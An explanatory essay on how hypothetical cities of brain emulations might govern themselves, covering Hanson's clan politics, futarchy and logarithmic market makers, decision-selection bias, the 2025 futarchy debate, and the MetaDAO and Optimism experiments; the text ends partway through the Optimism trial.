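# How Cities of Brain Emulations Might Govern Themselves: Decision Markets, Auctions and Clan Politics

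## The emulation city-state and the question of who governs it

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Futurists and novelists have long imagined such models. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and enlarged 2018), the economist Robin Hanson assumes they exist and works out what sort of economy would follow if they were cheap. He arrives at a world of copied workers living in a few very large, dense cities that govern themselves. He suggests that these cities may use betting markets to choose policies and auctions to share out space and power, and that shifting alliances among groups of copies may dominate their politics.

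*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between an emulation and a good imitation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or would know that it had none, because it reproduces the brain processes that produced the diary. So Hanson's citizens are recognisable people with human loyalties and ambitions, and much of what historians know about human politics should apply to them.

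According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the adult fruit fly brain and built whole-brain fly models that reproduce known circuit behaviour. But no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away".

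Hanson assumes that engineers can emulate brains, copy the emulations and run them at different speeds. He also assumes that brains are too complicated to redesign, so an emulation stays close to the person it came from, apart from a limited set of tweaks. Finally, he assumes that artificial intelligence built without copying a brain will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so employers will want emulated workers for a substantial period. This last assumption now looks the most doubtful, because AI has advanced quickly since 2016 while emulation has not progressed beyond the fly. The scenario is still an unusually detailed attempt to work out how people who can copy themselves would do business and share power. In a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of future situations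 if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10 per cent if they are in doubt.

### Copies, speeds, spurs and clans

Copying an emulation means loading it onto blank hardware. This creates a second person with the same memories and mental habits, whose experience diverges from the first one's from then on. All the copies of one original human make up a *clan*.

The cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Hanson thinks this holds from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. He expects the typical working emulation to run at about a thousand times human speed, so that it experiences an hour as about six weeks.

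Cheap copying also lets employers use *spurs*, copies made at the start of the working day and ended or retired by its close. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, and he expects them to do most of the work, often in tasks of about a subjective hour. Much of the saving comes from rest. As Slate Star Codex explains, one emulation sleeps for a night, and the employer then copies the rested mind as often as it likes. Whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends. Hanson thinks emulations would regard that end as the loss of a stretch of memory rather than as death, though most readers balk at the thought of a person agreeing to stop existing at the end of a workday. Not all emulations would need to agree, because employers would copy the ones who did, and those would soon be the majority.

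The same logic applies to wages. The reviewer imagines that Google needs a thousand programmers. Today it must find a thousand people, and the last of them will be much worse than the first. With emulations it finds one excellent programmer and copies her. When employers can copy the best workers at will, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy, which for an emulation means rent on hardware and about as much again for energy and cooling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, reaches the same conclusion by considering population growth. A copy is an adult from its first moment, so a population of uploads (his word for emulations) could double in days, and no economy could grow fast enough to keep average income up. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said his emulation economy would double roughly every month, against about every fifteen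 years now, but a population that doubled in days would still outgrow it.

It is less clear how close to subsistence wages would settle. Hanson expects almost all wages to lie within about a factor of four of running costs once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Bayesian Investor objects in *Book review* that it matters a great deal whether the margin is 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and a commenter beneath the review, evidently Hanson, guesses that 10 per cent is typical. An emulation with a tenth of its income to spare has little to spend on politics by itself, but its clan has plenty because it pools money across a huge membership.

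Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Everyone would know each of these clans by a single name, such as "John", and the clans would know one another very well and discriminate against clans with fewer copies. If a thousand clans shared a population of a trillion equally, each would have a billion members. Emulations would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even an identical twin, so Hanson makes the clan the unit of finance, legal liability, labour bargaining and politics. To stay united, clans would try to keep their members from arguing or competing with one another. Such a city would have perhaps a thousand important political actors, about as many as a large parliament has members, but each would be a clan of copies of one person. The figure of 1,000 is a working guess, and Hanson's variations on his main scenario include one with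 many more viable clans and one in which clans fragment.

### Why a few dense cities

People today gather in cities because being close together makes them more productive. In a passage from the book reproduced by ScienceGate, Hanson cites estimates that a city with twice the population of another produces about 10 per cent more per person and 21 per cent more patents, but also has 34 per cent higher congestion costs and more crime and disease. Cities settle at the size where these gains and losses balance.

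Emulations keep the gains and escape much of the congestion. They can meet in a virtual room without moving the computers that run their brains, so their meetings cause no traffic. Because congestion is the main limit on city growth, cities of emulations grow much larger, and most emulations end up in a few of them. Heat would be another limit, since city centres would be packed with computing hardware, but Hanson thinks that branching networks of cooling pipes, filling about half the city's volume, could remove enough of it.

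Signal delay stops the city from spreading out. A virtual meeting feels natural only if the signal makes its round trip within the participants' reaction time, which for a human is about a tenth of a second. For an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, it is a ten-thousandth of a second. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the participants can be at most 15 kilometres apart, which is the limit Hanson gives for emulations at this speed. At ten thousand times human speed, the limit falls to a kilometre and a half. Fast minds must therefore live close together or put up with stilted conversation, and they can only correspond with ordinary colleagues in other cities. Travel is even slower, since a one-hour journey by road takes the thousandfold emulation six weeks of its subjective time. These delays keep cities fairly separate, which is why Hanson writes of city-states.

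Hanson suggests that the era of emulations might last only a year or two on the calendar. To a citizen running at the typical speed, that would be one or two thousand years, long enough for constitutions to be written and replaced many times.

### The case for new institutions

One reason Hanson expects these cities to govern themselves in unfamiliar ways is competition. He argues that competition produces better social arrangements just as it produces better machines, and that the emulation economy, being more competitive than the present one, would eliminate unproductive organisations and habits faster. The new practices he lists as possible include juries of voters drawn at random and the sale of votes and citizenship. He discusses decision markets and combinatorial auctions in more detail. *Decision markets* are betting markets that forecast what would happen under each proposed policy.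 *Combinatorial auctions* let bidders name a price for a whole package, such as a site together with its power and cooling.

The speed of growth gives the argument some support. If two cities start at the same size, and one doubles its economy every 30 days while a slightly worse-run rival takes 33, the first city's economy will be more than twice as large after a year. A small difference in the quality of government would soon become a large difference in size and power.

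The second reason is that the first emulation cities would have fewer existing commitments than present-day cities. Hanson explains this in *Em City By Combo Auction*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had argued that combinatorial auctions could improve land use in present-day cities, but he despaired of seeing this happen because rich, settled places have property rights and regulations that many people want to keep. Places competing to be among the first emulation cities would be rebuilding their economies in a hurry anyway, and getting in early would bring a lasting advantage, so their founders might accept arrangements that an established city would refuse. Hanson imagines auctions that allocate the city's space and utilities, with the basic auction rules chosen through *futarchy*, his name for a system that uses politics to choose the outcome a government should pursue and decision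 markets to choose the policies that would bring it about.

Slate Star Codex calls the first of these arguments a "dangerous assumption", citing John Watkins, an engineer who predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. English still uses all three. The reviewer also reads the book partly as a manifesto, since Hanson has spent decades promoting prediction markets with little success, and in the future he describes, they succeed. Hanson's motive does not settle whether he is right, but the example of the letters points to a gap in the argument. Competition removes an inefficient practice only if the inefficiency harms its users enough to matter and if rivals without the practice can replace them. The economy's monthly doubling helps with the first condition. The second is harder to meet in Hanson's scenario because he expects only a few cities,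 and competition among a few weeds out bad constitutions much less reliably than competition among thousands. It would also favour whatever makes a city grow, whether that is a decision market or a competent autocrat.

### How firmly Hanson makes his political claims

*The Age of Em* covers a vast range of subjects, and only a small share of it is about government. Slate Star Codex counts two pages on the swear words of the future, and Bayesian Investor complains that the future of democracy gets less than twice as much space as swearing. In his chapter summaries, Hanson states some claims plainly and hedges others with "may" or "seems".

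| How Hanson words it | What he claims |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | Clans are units of politics. One vote for each emulation works badly. Strong central rulers are more feasible among emulations. |
| "Can" | Decision markets can help advise governments on key decisions. Combinatorial auctions can help allocate things whose values depend on one another. |
| "Seems feasible" | Votes weighted by the speed of the voter, although this requires intrusive monitoring. |
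| "May" | Competitive clans and cities commit themselves to government by decision market, with profit or long-term influence as the goal. Shifting coalitions of clans dominate the politics of firms and cities, at a high cost in lobbying and upheaval. Emulations try many policies to curb those coalitions. |

A summary can lose qualifications that the full chapter contains, so small differences in wording deserve little weight, but one difference is large. The book's best-known political ideas, cities run by decision market and politics dominated by clan coalitions, are both in the weakest class of claims, while the claim about strong rulers is in the firmest. Hanson claims that one ruler could hold power more easily than in a human society, but he does not predict that one will. His reasons are that a leader could run faster than everyone else, fill sensitive posts with spurs and use a sealed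 form of inspection to reassure wary citizens. The same few pages therefore describe one mechanism that would keep power moving among many clans and another that would help someone concentrate it.

### One authority or many

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls the extreme case of concentrated power a *singleton*, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, an upload that had made itself superintelligent and taken over, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Bostrom stresses that a singleton can contain many independent agents with goals of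 their own, as a liberal state does. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

The definition of a singleton applies to the whole world. A tyrant who ruled one of ten rival emulation cities would not be a singleton. A federation that bound all ten could be one, even if a thousand clans balanced each other inside it. We therefore have to ask both within each city and among the cities whether emulation politics would keep many factions in balance or produce a single authority.

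The answer matters for Hanson's institutions as well as for liberty. Bostrom observes that when a single state stagnates today, others may overtake it, invade it, attract its people or set an example for its reformers, and that a bad singleton would face none of these checks. Hanson relies on much the same pressures to spread decision markets and auctions. If one authority absorbed the cities, the process meant to improve their government would stop. Low wages also depend on divided power. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination could prevent them by restricting copying, though he doubts that anyone could manage the surveillance this would need.

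Hanson's scenario cannot by itself show whether power would stay divided among clans or become unified, because he generally assumes competitive markets and light regulation from the start and treats stronger global governance as one of his variations. Human alliances shift because no one can prove that they will stay loyal. In an earlier essay, Bostrom speculates that more advanced beings might let others scan their minds and might fix their own motives, permanently binding themselves to one alliance. If clans could do this, the winning alliance would not have to fear defection, and Bostrom counts such an alliance as a kind of singleton. Otherwise, clans would keep changing partners, as Hanson expects.

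## Decision markets: choosing a city's policies by price

Whichever clans dominate an emulation city, someone has to decide whether to lay another cooling main or raise the rent on hardware in the centre. The people who know most about the likely effects work all over the city, and each has a clan's interests to consider. A decision market pays them to reveal what they know by letting them bet on those effects. Hanson (2026), in *My Best Idea*, dates the idea to 25 April 1996 and describes it as a simple combination of two much older ideas, that speculative markets gather scattered information well and that information is valuable mainly when it bears on a particular decision.

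A few years later he extended the idea to whole governments and called it futarchy. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that speculators then bet on it. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that only combining information needs a new method.

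### From proposal to decision

Suppose a city council is considering the cooling main. Before anyone bets, the city must choose an outcome measure, in this case its revenue over the coming month, rescaled so that 0 is the worst plausible figure and 1 is the best. Someone then admits the proposal to the list, worded precisely enough for a court to decide later whether the city carried it out. Control of the measure and the list is itself a source of power.

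The operator now opens two markets. Both trade a share that pays the rescaled revenue at the end of the month, so a revenue of 0.63 pays 63 cents. Trades in the adoption market are cancelled and refunded if the city doesn't build the main, and trades in the other market are cancelled and refunded if it does. A trader who expects revenue of 0.63 with the main can therefore buy at 58 cents in the adoption market without guessing what the council will do.

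Suppose the prices settle at 0.58 with the main and 0.55 without it. The city builds the main, the operator refunds everyone who traded in the rejection market, and a month later the holders of adoption shares collect a payout based on the actual revenue. The refunds are unavoidable because, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out, bets about a policy that nobody adopted concern an event that can no longer happen.

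A market can produce the same estimate without refunds. Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, give the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. A bank takes in a dollar and issues four certificates, one for each combination of war or peace with moving or staying. Exactly one will pay a dollar, so the bank runs no risk. If the certificate for "war and troops move" trades at 8 cents, and a claim that pays a dollar whenever the troops move trades at 40 cents, traders put the chance of war at 8 divided by 40, or 20 per cent, if the troops move. If the matching prices for staying are 6 cents and 60 cents, the chance of war is 10 per cent, which favours keeping the troops where they are.

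An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience a calendar month as about 82 years, so a trader in the cooling market would wait a lifetime to be paid. Even a measure that settled in nine hours would feel like a year's wait. In an economy that doubles every month, nobody would leave cash in such a market unless the operator kept the stakes invested in something that grew as fast. The wait alone might tempt a city to choose measures that settle quickly. If the city had shareholders, it could instead settle the bets on its share price, which already reflects what investors expect in the distant future.

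### A market maker that always quotes a price

Most proposals would interest only a few people, so a trader who knows something about one cooling main might find nobody to trade with. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, addresses this with an automatic trader, subsidised by a sponsor, that always quotes a price.

Hanson starts with a scoring rule, a formula for paying a forecaster. Under the logarithmic rule, her pay rises with the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, and she expects to earn most by reporting what she believes. Hanson lets anyone replace the current forecast if they pay the previous forecaster the score the old forecast earned. Newcomers therefore gain only by improving on the forecast they found. The sponsor pays the difference between the scores of the starting forecast and the last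 one, however many people trade in between.

In practice people buy shares. Let $q_i$ be the number of shares in outcome $i$ that the market maker has sold, and let $b$ be a number that the sponsor chooses. The market maker charges each buyer the increase in

$$C(q) = b \ln\left(\sum_i e^{q_i/b}\right),$$

which makes the current price of outcome $i$

$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}.$$

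With $n$ outcomes that start at equal prices, the sponsor can never lose more than $b \ln n$.

With $b = 10{,}000$ and two outcomes each priced at 0.50, moving one of them to 0.60 takes $10{,}000 \times \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 4,055 shares. These cost $10{,}000 \times \ln(0.5/0.4)$, or about 2,231 dollars, an average of 55 cents a share. The buyer gains about 1,823 dollars if the outcome happens and otherwise loses the 2,231. A trader who thinks the chance is 60 per cent expects a profit of about 201 dollars. She stops at 0.60 because she would expect to lose on any further share. The sponsor can lose at most $10{,}000 \times \ln 2$, or about 6,931 dollars, and comes near that only if traders push the price almost to certainty and turn out to be right. A decision needs two of these market makers, one for each branch, but the operator cancels one of them, so the sponsor's maximum loss on the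 whole decision is still 6,931 dollars.

The choice of $b$ determines how much the sponsor pays for information. With $b$ at 1,000 the sponsor risks only 693 dollars, but a trader who knows the true chance is 60 per cent expects to make only 20 dollars, and she may not bother. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* recommends setting $b$ by the importance of the question and lowering it once key facts become public, so that the sponsor doesn't pay for what everyone already knows. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected payment by opening the market at their own honest estimate. With $b$ at 10,000, a sponsor who opens at 0.90 expects to pay no more than about 3,251 dollars, but could pay about 23,000 if the unlikely outcome occurs and traders see it coming.

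The logarithmic rule also suits decision markets because a bet on revenue *given* that the city builds the main leaves the estimated chance of building unchanged. Hanson proves that, with three or more possible events, no other rule of this family has this property. Letting people bet on combinations also costs the sponsor nothing extra. Thirty pending proposals can turn out in more than a billion ways, yet a single market over all of them needs no larger subsidy than thirty separate ones, about 208,000 at this value of $b$. However, updating the prices of so many combinations can be computationally intractable in the worst case, and in an emulation city the processors doing this work could otherwise run citizens.

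### What a city would maximise

For a nation, Hanson's measure is an improved version of gross domestic product. He wants the agencies that calculate it to be independent of other institutions, with enough redundancy and monitoring to deter corruption. He would also let courts strike down some changes to the definition. The measure can include actions that voters consider bad in themselves, as well as results, so an emulation city could include a penalty for ending spurs against their will.

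*The Age of Em* suggests that competitive cities and clans may aim at profit or at long-term influence. A city's profit would be what it earns from rents and fees minus what it spends to run the city. If the council raises rents by ten million, the city's profit goes up by ten million and the residents are poorer by the same amount. A market that forecasts profit would show a gain, at least until residents start to leave, while a market that forecasts total income would show no change. The period measured also matters. A deal that brings in eight million this month and loses three million in each of the next five passes if the measure is this month's profit, but fails if it is profit over half a year.

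Influence is harder to define. Perhaps the nearest workable measure would be the share of the world's wealth that a city or clan will hold at some later date, which can rise because others do badly. Suppose a trade restriction would cost one city 2 per cent of its wealth and an equally rich city 10 per cent. The first city would reject the restriction if its decision market were based on profit, but adopt it if the market were based on influence, because its share of their joint wealth would rise from 50 to about 52 per cent. Cities that maximise influence would therefore adopt policies that leave everybody poorer, provided their rivals lose more.

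The cryptographer Ralph Merkle proposed a different measure of welfare in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016). A DAO is an organisation run by rules written in software, and Hanson has noted that people who want to govern DAOs are interested in futarchy. Merkle would ask each citizen once a year to rate the past year from 0 to 1, and the average would be the collective welfare. Markets would forecast its future values, and a bill would become law if the forecasts were higher with it than without it. Misery would lower this measure even when it was profitable.

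Merkle's average works less well when citizens can copy themselves. If a city of 100 million emulations has an average rating of 0.6 and a cheerful clan adds 50 million copies who rate their lives at 0.9, the average rises to 0.7, though no earlier resident is better off. Ending the lives of discontented residents would also raise it. The city would also have to decide whether a year means a calendar year, which the typical emulation experiences as a thousand years, and how to count a spur that lives for a day and never rates anything. Total output has the opposite fault, since it rises whenever the city adds a worker who produces anything, however poor everyone becomes. Profit does not measure population, which may be a reason to expect copyable people to settle on it, but it does not measure their happiness either.

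### When prices track the council's secrets

Even with a perfect measure, the difference between the two prices may not reflect the policy's effect. Suppose a policy has no effect, and the council adopts it when it privately knows that times are good and rejects it otherwise. Revenue is 0.7 in good times and 0.4 in bad. Traders who know how the council decides will pay 0.7 for adoption shares and 0.4 for rejection shares. Both prices are accurate, but the 0.3 difference wrongly suggests that the policy raises revenue.

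This can happen even if the council's knowledge is imperfect. If good and bad times are equally likely and the council judges them correctly four times in five, the prices are 0.64 and 0.46, a false gain of 0.18. A policy that reduced revenue by 0.1 would still appear to raise it by 0.08.

Statisticians call this problem confounding. The price estimates the city's revenue given that the council has adopted the policy, but the city wants to know what would happen if it adopted the policy regardless of conditions at the time. The blogger Anders_H made this point about futarchy in 2015, in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, using an invented election in which the choice of president had no effect on the chance of a nuclear attack, but that chance still differed depending on who won.

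Hanson's 2002 slides already list this problem, "decision selection bias", among those to discuss. His later *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company considering whether to dismiss its chief executive. Speculators have only a rough idea of the share price under each choice, while the decision depends on the exact values. On the speculators' own best information the company should dismiss her, but the share price conditional on keeping her is higher. Hanson constructed this example as a worst case, and judges from other patterns of correlation that the bias is rarely serious. He says it arises only when the decision makers use information that the prices don't reflect. He proposes letting insiders trade, or letting the prices determine the decision, at a clearly announced time.

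Emulations might find it easier than humans do to let insiders trade. A city could copy a councillor, let the copy trade on everything the councillor knows, and then end or retire it. The copy's bets would reveal some of that knowledge, as intended, but the copy could not gossip afterwards. Hanson does not propose this in his posts on the bias. The copy would also have to care about its winnings, which presumably means paying them to its clan, and the clan may have its own reasons to want the policy.

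### The dispute of 2025

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that choosing policies by market price does not remove the bias. In one of the post's thought experiments, you think a bent coin is equally likely to land heads 20 per cent or 60 per cent of the time, an average of 40 per cent. Someone sells you a contract that pays a dollar for heads, but will scan the coin first and refund you unless heads is the likelier result. You should pay up to 60 cents, because the bet goes ahead only if the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A market that refunds trades on the losing option also screens out bad options, though less reliably than the scanner, so traders bid more than they believe the option is worth.

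Dynomight then showed that such a market can rank two options wrongly. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the operator will flip the coin with the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders expect someone to discover the truth about B before the market closes, they should pay more for B. If B turns out to be all tails, its price collapses, the operator flips A, and they get their money back.

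Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, set up the experiment so that the nature of coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Traders bid B far above A. Dynomight had predicted this result, which *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also recounts. But by the close, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right. Dynomight answered with a version in which the closing time is random. Each day the operator draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once, and if it is 2, the operator reveals the nature of coin B. Otherwise, nothing changes.

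Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that both versions produce badly biased prices. The error in the random version is easy to calculate. The market is as likely to close before the revelation as after it. With B in the lead, bets on B always stand if the market closes first and stand 59 per cent of the time if the revelation comes first, so they stand in 79.5 per cent of cases overall. B lands heads in 59 per cent of cases, so a share in B is worth 0.59 divided by 0.795, or about 74 cents, and the operator flips the worse coin when the market closes early. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But B would still lead if its chance of heads were as low as 43 per cent, and flipping it would then lower the chance of heads by 17 points.

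When all the news is out before the close, the bias affects only options that are unlikely to win, as a commenter on Dynomight's post had argued, because a bidder who pushes an option into first place loses the protection of the refund. In the random version, however, B leads and is still overpriced.

Hanson replies that the problem arises only if the market sets a price, then new information arrives, and only then someone decides. His advice is "Don't do that." If the city is unsure when it will need to decide, it can hold a market just before each possible moment, with "wait" as an option. In the coin example, if everyone knew that the truth about B would come out tomorrow, waiting would be worth 0.59 plus 0.41 times 0.60, about 84 cents, against 60 cents for flipping A today. The market would therefore correctly price waiting higher.

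The exchange left one disagreement unresolved. Dynomight asked in the comments whether Hanson claimed that prices converge on the causal effect. Hanson answered that they converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that a decision maker should want that estimate. The council example counts against this advice, because 0.7 and 0.4 are the estimates that win bets, and a city that acted on the gap between them would pay for a useless policy. Hanson's practical argument about timing is stronger, but an emulation city would have trouble following it. A minute between the close and the decision would give the typical emulation about 17 subjective hours to learn something new, and faster ones longer, so software would have to apply the price rule the instant the market closed.

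### A statue that signals good times

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise even without insiders or late news. In its example, someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Everyone agrees that the statue would do slightly more harm than good. But if traders believe that a market approves such things only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for shares conditional on approval, and their bids will make approval more likely. The essay calls this shared belief a superstition. The same bias can count against a useful bailout, since traders may pay less for shares conditional on approval because approval would suggest that a crisis was coming. The effect is strongest when traders are unsure about the state of the economy, which is when a city would most want their combined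 opinion.

This equilibrium is possible, but the essay goes too far in treating it as the normal one. A rich trader confident that the statue was a waste could buy rejection shares until rejection took the lead, and would then hold shares that paid more than they cost. The superstition survives only if no such trader exists, or if the others read her purchases as bad news about the economy. The essay's objection about what the trades pay for is stronger. Selling approval shares until the statue loses earns nothing, because the city rejects the statue and the operator cancels the sale. A decision market therefore gives traders little reward for exposing a bad proposal, and computer scientists have made that objection precise.

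### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a decision maker who asks an expert how likely each action is to succeed and takes the one with the highest estimate. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, gives the expert good incentives in this setting. Chen, Kash and colleagues explain the problem in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The decision maker can check only the forecast for the chosen action, so an expert may prefer one action to another just because her forecast of it will pay better.

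Suppose a city must build one of two projects, and each market uses the market maker described above with $b$ at 10,000. Project A is priced at 0.55, which matches its real chance of success. Project B is priced at 0.60, but one trader knows that its real chance is 0.10. If she sells B down to 0.10, the city builds A, the operator cancels her trades in B and she earns nothing. If she also sells A down to 0.09, the city builds B, the project far more likely to fail. The operator then cancels only her trades in A, and she expects to make about 5,500 on B. This works only if she trades last, since anyone else who saw A at 0.09 would buy it. Among emulations, the last to trade would probably be whoever could afford to run fastest.

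Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the city to give every action some chance of selection, however low its price, and to divide the payment for a forecast by the chance that the city had of choosing that action. The first condition is known as full support. If the city has a one in a hundred chance of building an unpopular project, it pays a hundred times as much for forecasts about that project when it does build it. The larger payment offsets the lower chance, so the trader expects the same reward for her knowledge of B whichever project has the higher price, and she no longer has a reason to push down A's price. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) extends the result to markets that trade in shares, and adds that forecasters need not know the exact decision rule as long as they trust it to have full support.

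In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen and colleagues also analyse a simpler arrangement, in which the decision maker asks one expert for a recommendation and ties the expert's pay to the decision maker's interests. A city that maximised profit could do this by paying an adviser in city shares, but it would lose everyone else's knowledge, and gathering that knowledge was the reason for holding a market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes it as a hard problem in general to make real decisions with a prediction-market mechanism.

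### Deciding at random, and what it costs

Random decisions also remove the confounding, because a coin flip doesn't depend on the council's private knowledge of good times. How well this works depends on the share of decisions made at random and the rule for settling bets. If the council flips a coin in 5 per cent of cases and otherwise follows its private knowledge, the false gain in the earlier example falls only from 0.30 to 0.285. The essay on the bronze bull derives the general result that a small share of random decisions shrinks the bias by the same share.

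The cure works fully if bets stand only when the policy is chosen at random. Hanson once suggested that the decision maker roll two dice and, on a double one, flip a coin to choose the policy, with traders betting on the outcome in that case. Traders would then price the outcome at 0.55 with or without the useless policy, the average of good and bad times. But a double one comes up on average once in 36 rolls, so the operator refunds the bets the other 35 times. To keep the reward for information the same, the sponsor must make the market 36 times deeper, which raises its largest possible loss from 6,931 to about 250,000 but leaves its expected loss no higher. Traders also need 36 times the capital, unless the city runs many markets at once, settles one of them at random and lets traders use the same money for all. Because most bets are refunded, it also costs little to place bets merely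 to move the price.

Besides paying the subsidy, the city must sometimes act against its best information. Hanson observes that a city loses less by randomly dropping a change it was about to make than by randomly making one it had turned down, since dropping a change leaves things as they were and a bad change could be ruinous. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that the market would otherwise have accepted, which would give up about 5 per cent of the gains from good policies.

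A commenter asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the random choice, and the council example indicates that they would. If ordinary rejections count, the rejection price is about 0.41 and the false gain barely changes. If only random rejections count, they all occur in good times, when the council meant to adopt the proposal, so revenue is 0.7 with or without the policy and the false gain disappears.

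This version corrects the confounding but leaves the incentive problem, because the city never tries a proposal that the prices have rejected, which full support requires it to do sometimes. A trader who knows that an unpopular plan is excellent can still buy its shares until it wins, but one who knows that a popular plan is terrible has only the weak reward described above for stopping it. To give traders a reason to price both kinds of plan honestly, a city would have to adopt an occasional plan that its markets had rejected, with strict rules about which plans were eligible. Citizens would also have to trust that the random draw was fair. If the council could secretly redraw whenever it disliked the result, its private knowledge would again influence the decision, and traders would price the shares accordingly.

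## Tests of decision markets, and manipulation by large traders

Very few organisations have used a market to make a decision. Most of the practical evidence comes from companies whose employees bet on future outcomes, producing forecasts that managers could use or ignore. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz compared such markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company with the forecasts of each firm's own experts. The markets were more accurate at all three firms, reducing the mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) by as much as a quarter. Prices in Google's markets were too optimistic about the company, but pricing inefficiencies generally shrank as traders gained experience and less skilled traders left.

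Forecasting next week's car sales is easier than choosing between policies, because the sales figure will be known whatever anyone decides. Hanson has remarked that traders in most company trials forecast closing prices rather than real consequences. A firm with ten ideas for a new product can issue a share in each and pay the holders based on its closing price, so it never has to find out how the rejected products would have sold. But traders then make money by guessing what other traders will think, and they can make as much from a false rumour that everyone expects the others to believe as from the truth.

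Even accurate markets meet opposition inside a company. Mistakes Were Made's *MetaDAO* retells Hanson's example of a manager who has to ship software by a deadline. If a market forecasts that he will be late, he has time to fix the problem, but if he still misses the date, he can't claim that nobody saw it coming. The newsletter concludes that an organisation should use markets from the start, before anyone has a position to protect. Hanson makes a similar case for the first emulation cities, and one organisation has tried starting this way.

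### MetaDAO's binding markets

MetaDAO is a software-run organisation on the Solana blockchain. It launched on 8 November 2023 and began using markets to make its big decisions a week later. It measures outcomes by the price of its own token, META. Traders on a proposal deposit dollar-pegged tokens and receive PASS and FAIL versions of them, which they use to trade META in two separate markets. When trading ends, the software cancels the trades in the market for the outcome that didn't happen. Under the early rule, trading lasted five days, and a proposal passed if the average PASS price was more than 5 per cent above the average FAIL price. The margin has varied since, and Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* uses 3 per cent in its example.

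By one tally, the platform has handled at least 96 proposals across 14 organisations since its launch. Trading was thin for a long time, but Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* shows that volume on proposals rose from 205,000 dollars in the third quarter of 2025 to 3.6 million in the fourth, when the number of projects launched through MetaDAO and governed by its markets grew from two to eight. According to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*, MetaDAO's quarterly revenue then fell by almost 80 per cent, to 556,000 dollars in the first quarter of 2026, though in July its tokens were still worth about 108 million dollars in total and a rival called Umia was copying the design on other blockchains.

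These figures measure popularity. We can't judge from them whether the markets chose well, because MetaDAO had no committee ranking the same proposals for comparison. An academic case study, *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024), praises the open discussions and the freedom to take part anonymously, and finds that MetaDAO largely meets its criteria for a viable organisation. Those criteria concern how people deliberate, not whether their decisions turned out well.

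In March 2026, holders of the token of Ranger Finance, a trading platform that had raised money through MetaDAO, proposed to liquidate its treasury, accusing the team of misstating its 2025 revenue to attract investors. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and about 5 million dollars came out of the treasury and trading pools to be returned to holders. The decision split MetaDAO's users. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* reports that supporters saw it as a protection investors rarely get, while critics blamed impatient, ill-informed traders and feared that other founders would stay away.

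Both sides could be right, because traders only had to judge whether the token would be worth more with the money returned. When a company's token trades for less than its share of the company's cash, they will nearly always decide that it would, whatever the founders believe about next year. If an emulation city were run for its share price, the market would likewise favor closing it and evicting everyone in it whenever its hardware would sell for more than investors expected from future rents.

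### The Optimism experiment

In the spring of 2025, Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network, compared a decision market with a committee as ways to choose projects for grants. The grants were meant to attract deposits to the Superchain, its family of connected networks. Optimism measured success by the increase in *total value locked*, the dollar value of the deposits in a project's software. Its growth team shortlisted 22 projects. Forecasters ranked them by trading, and Optimism's Grants Council ranked them by its own method. The top five on each list were each to receive 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens.

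Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 5,898 trades by 430 forecasters, after the organisers excluded 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters bet play money, and people with a record in Optimism's governance got more of it. The organisers used the average price over the 24 hours to noon on 20 March, then measured deposits 84 days later.

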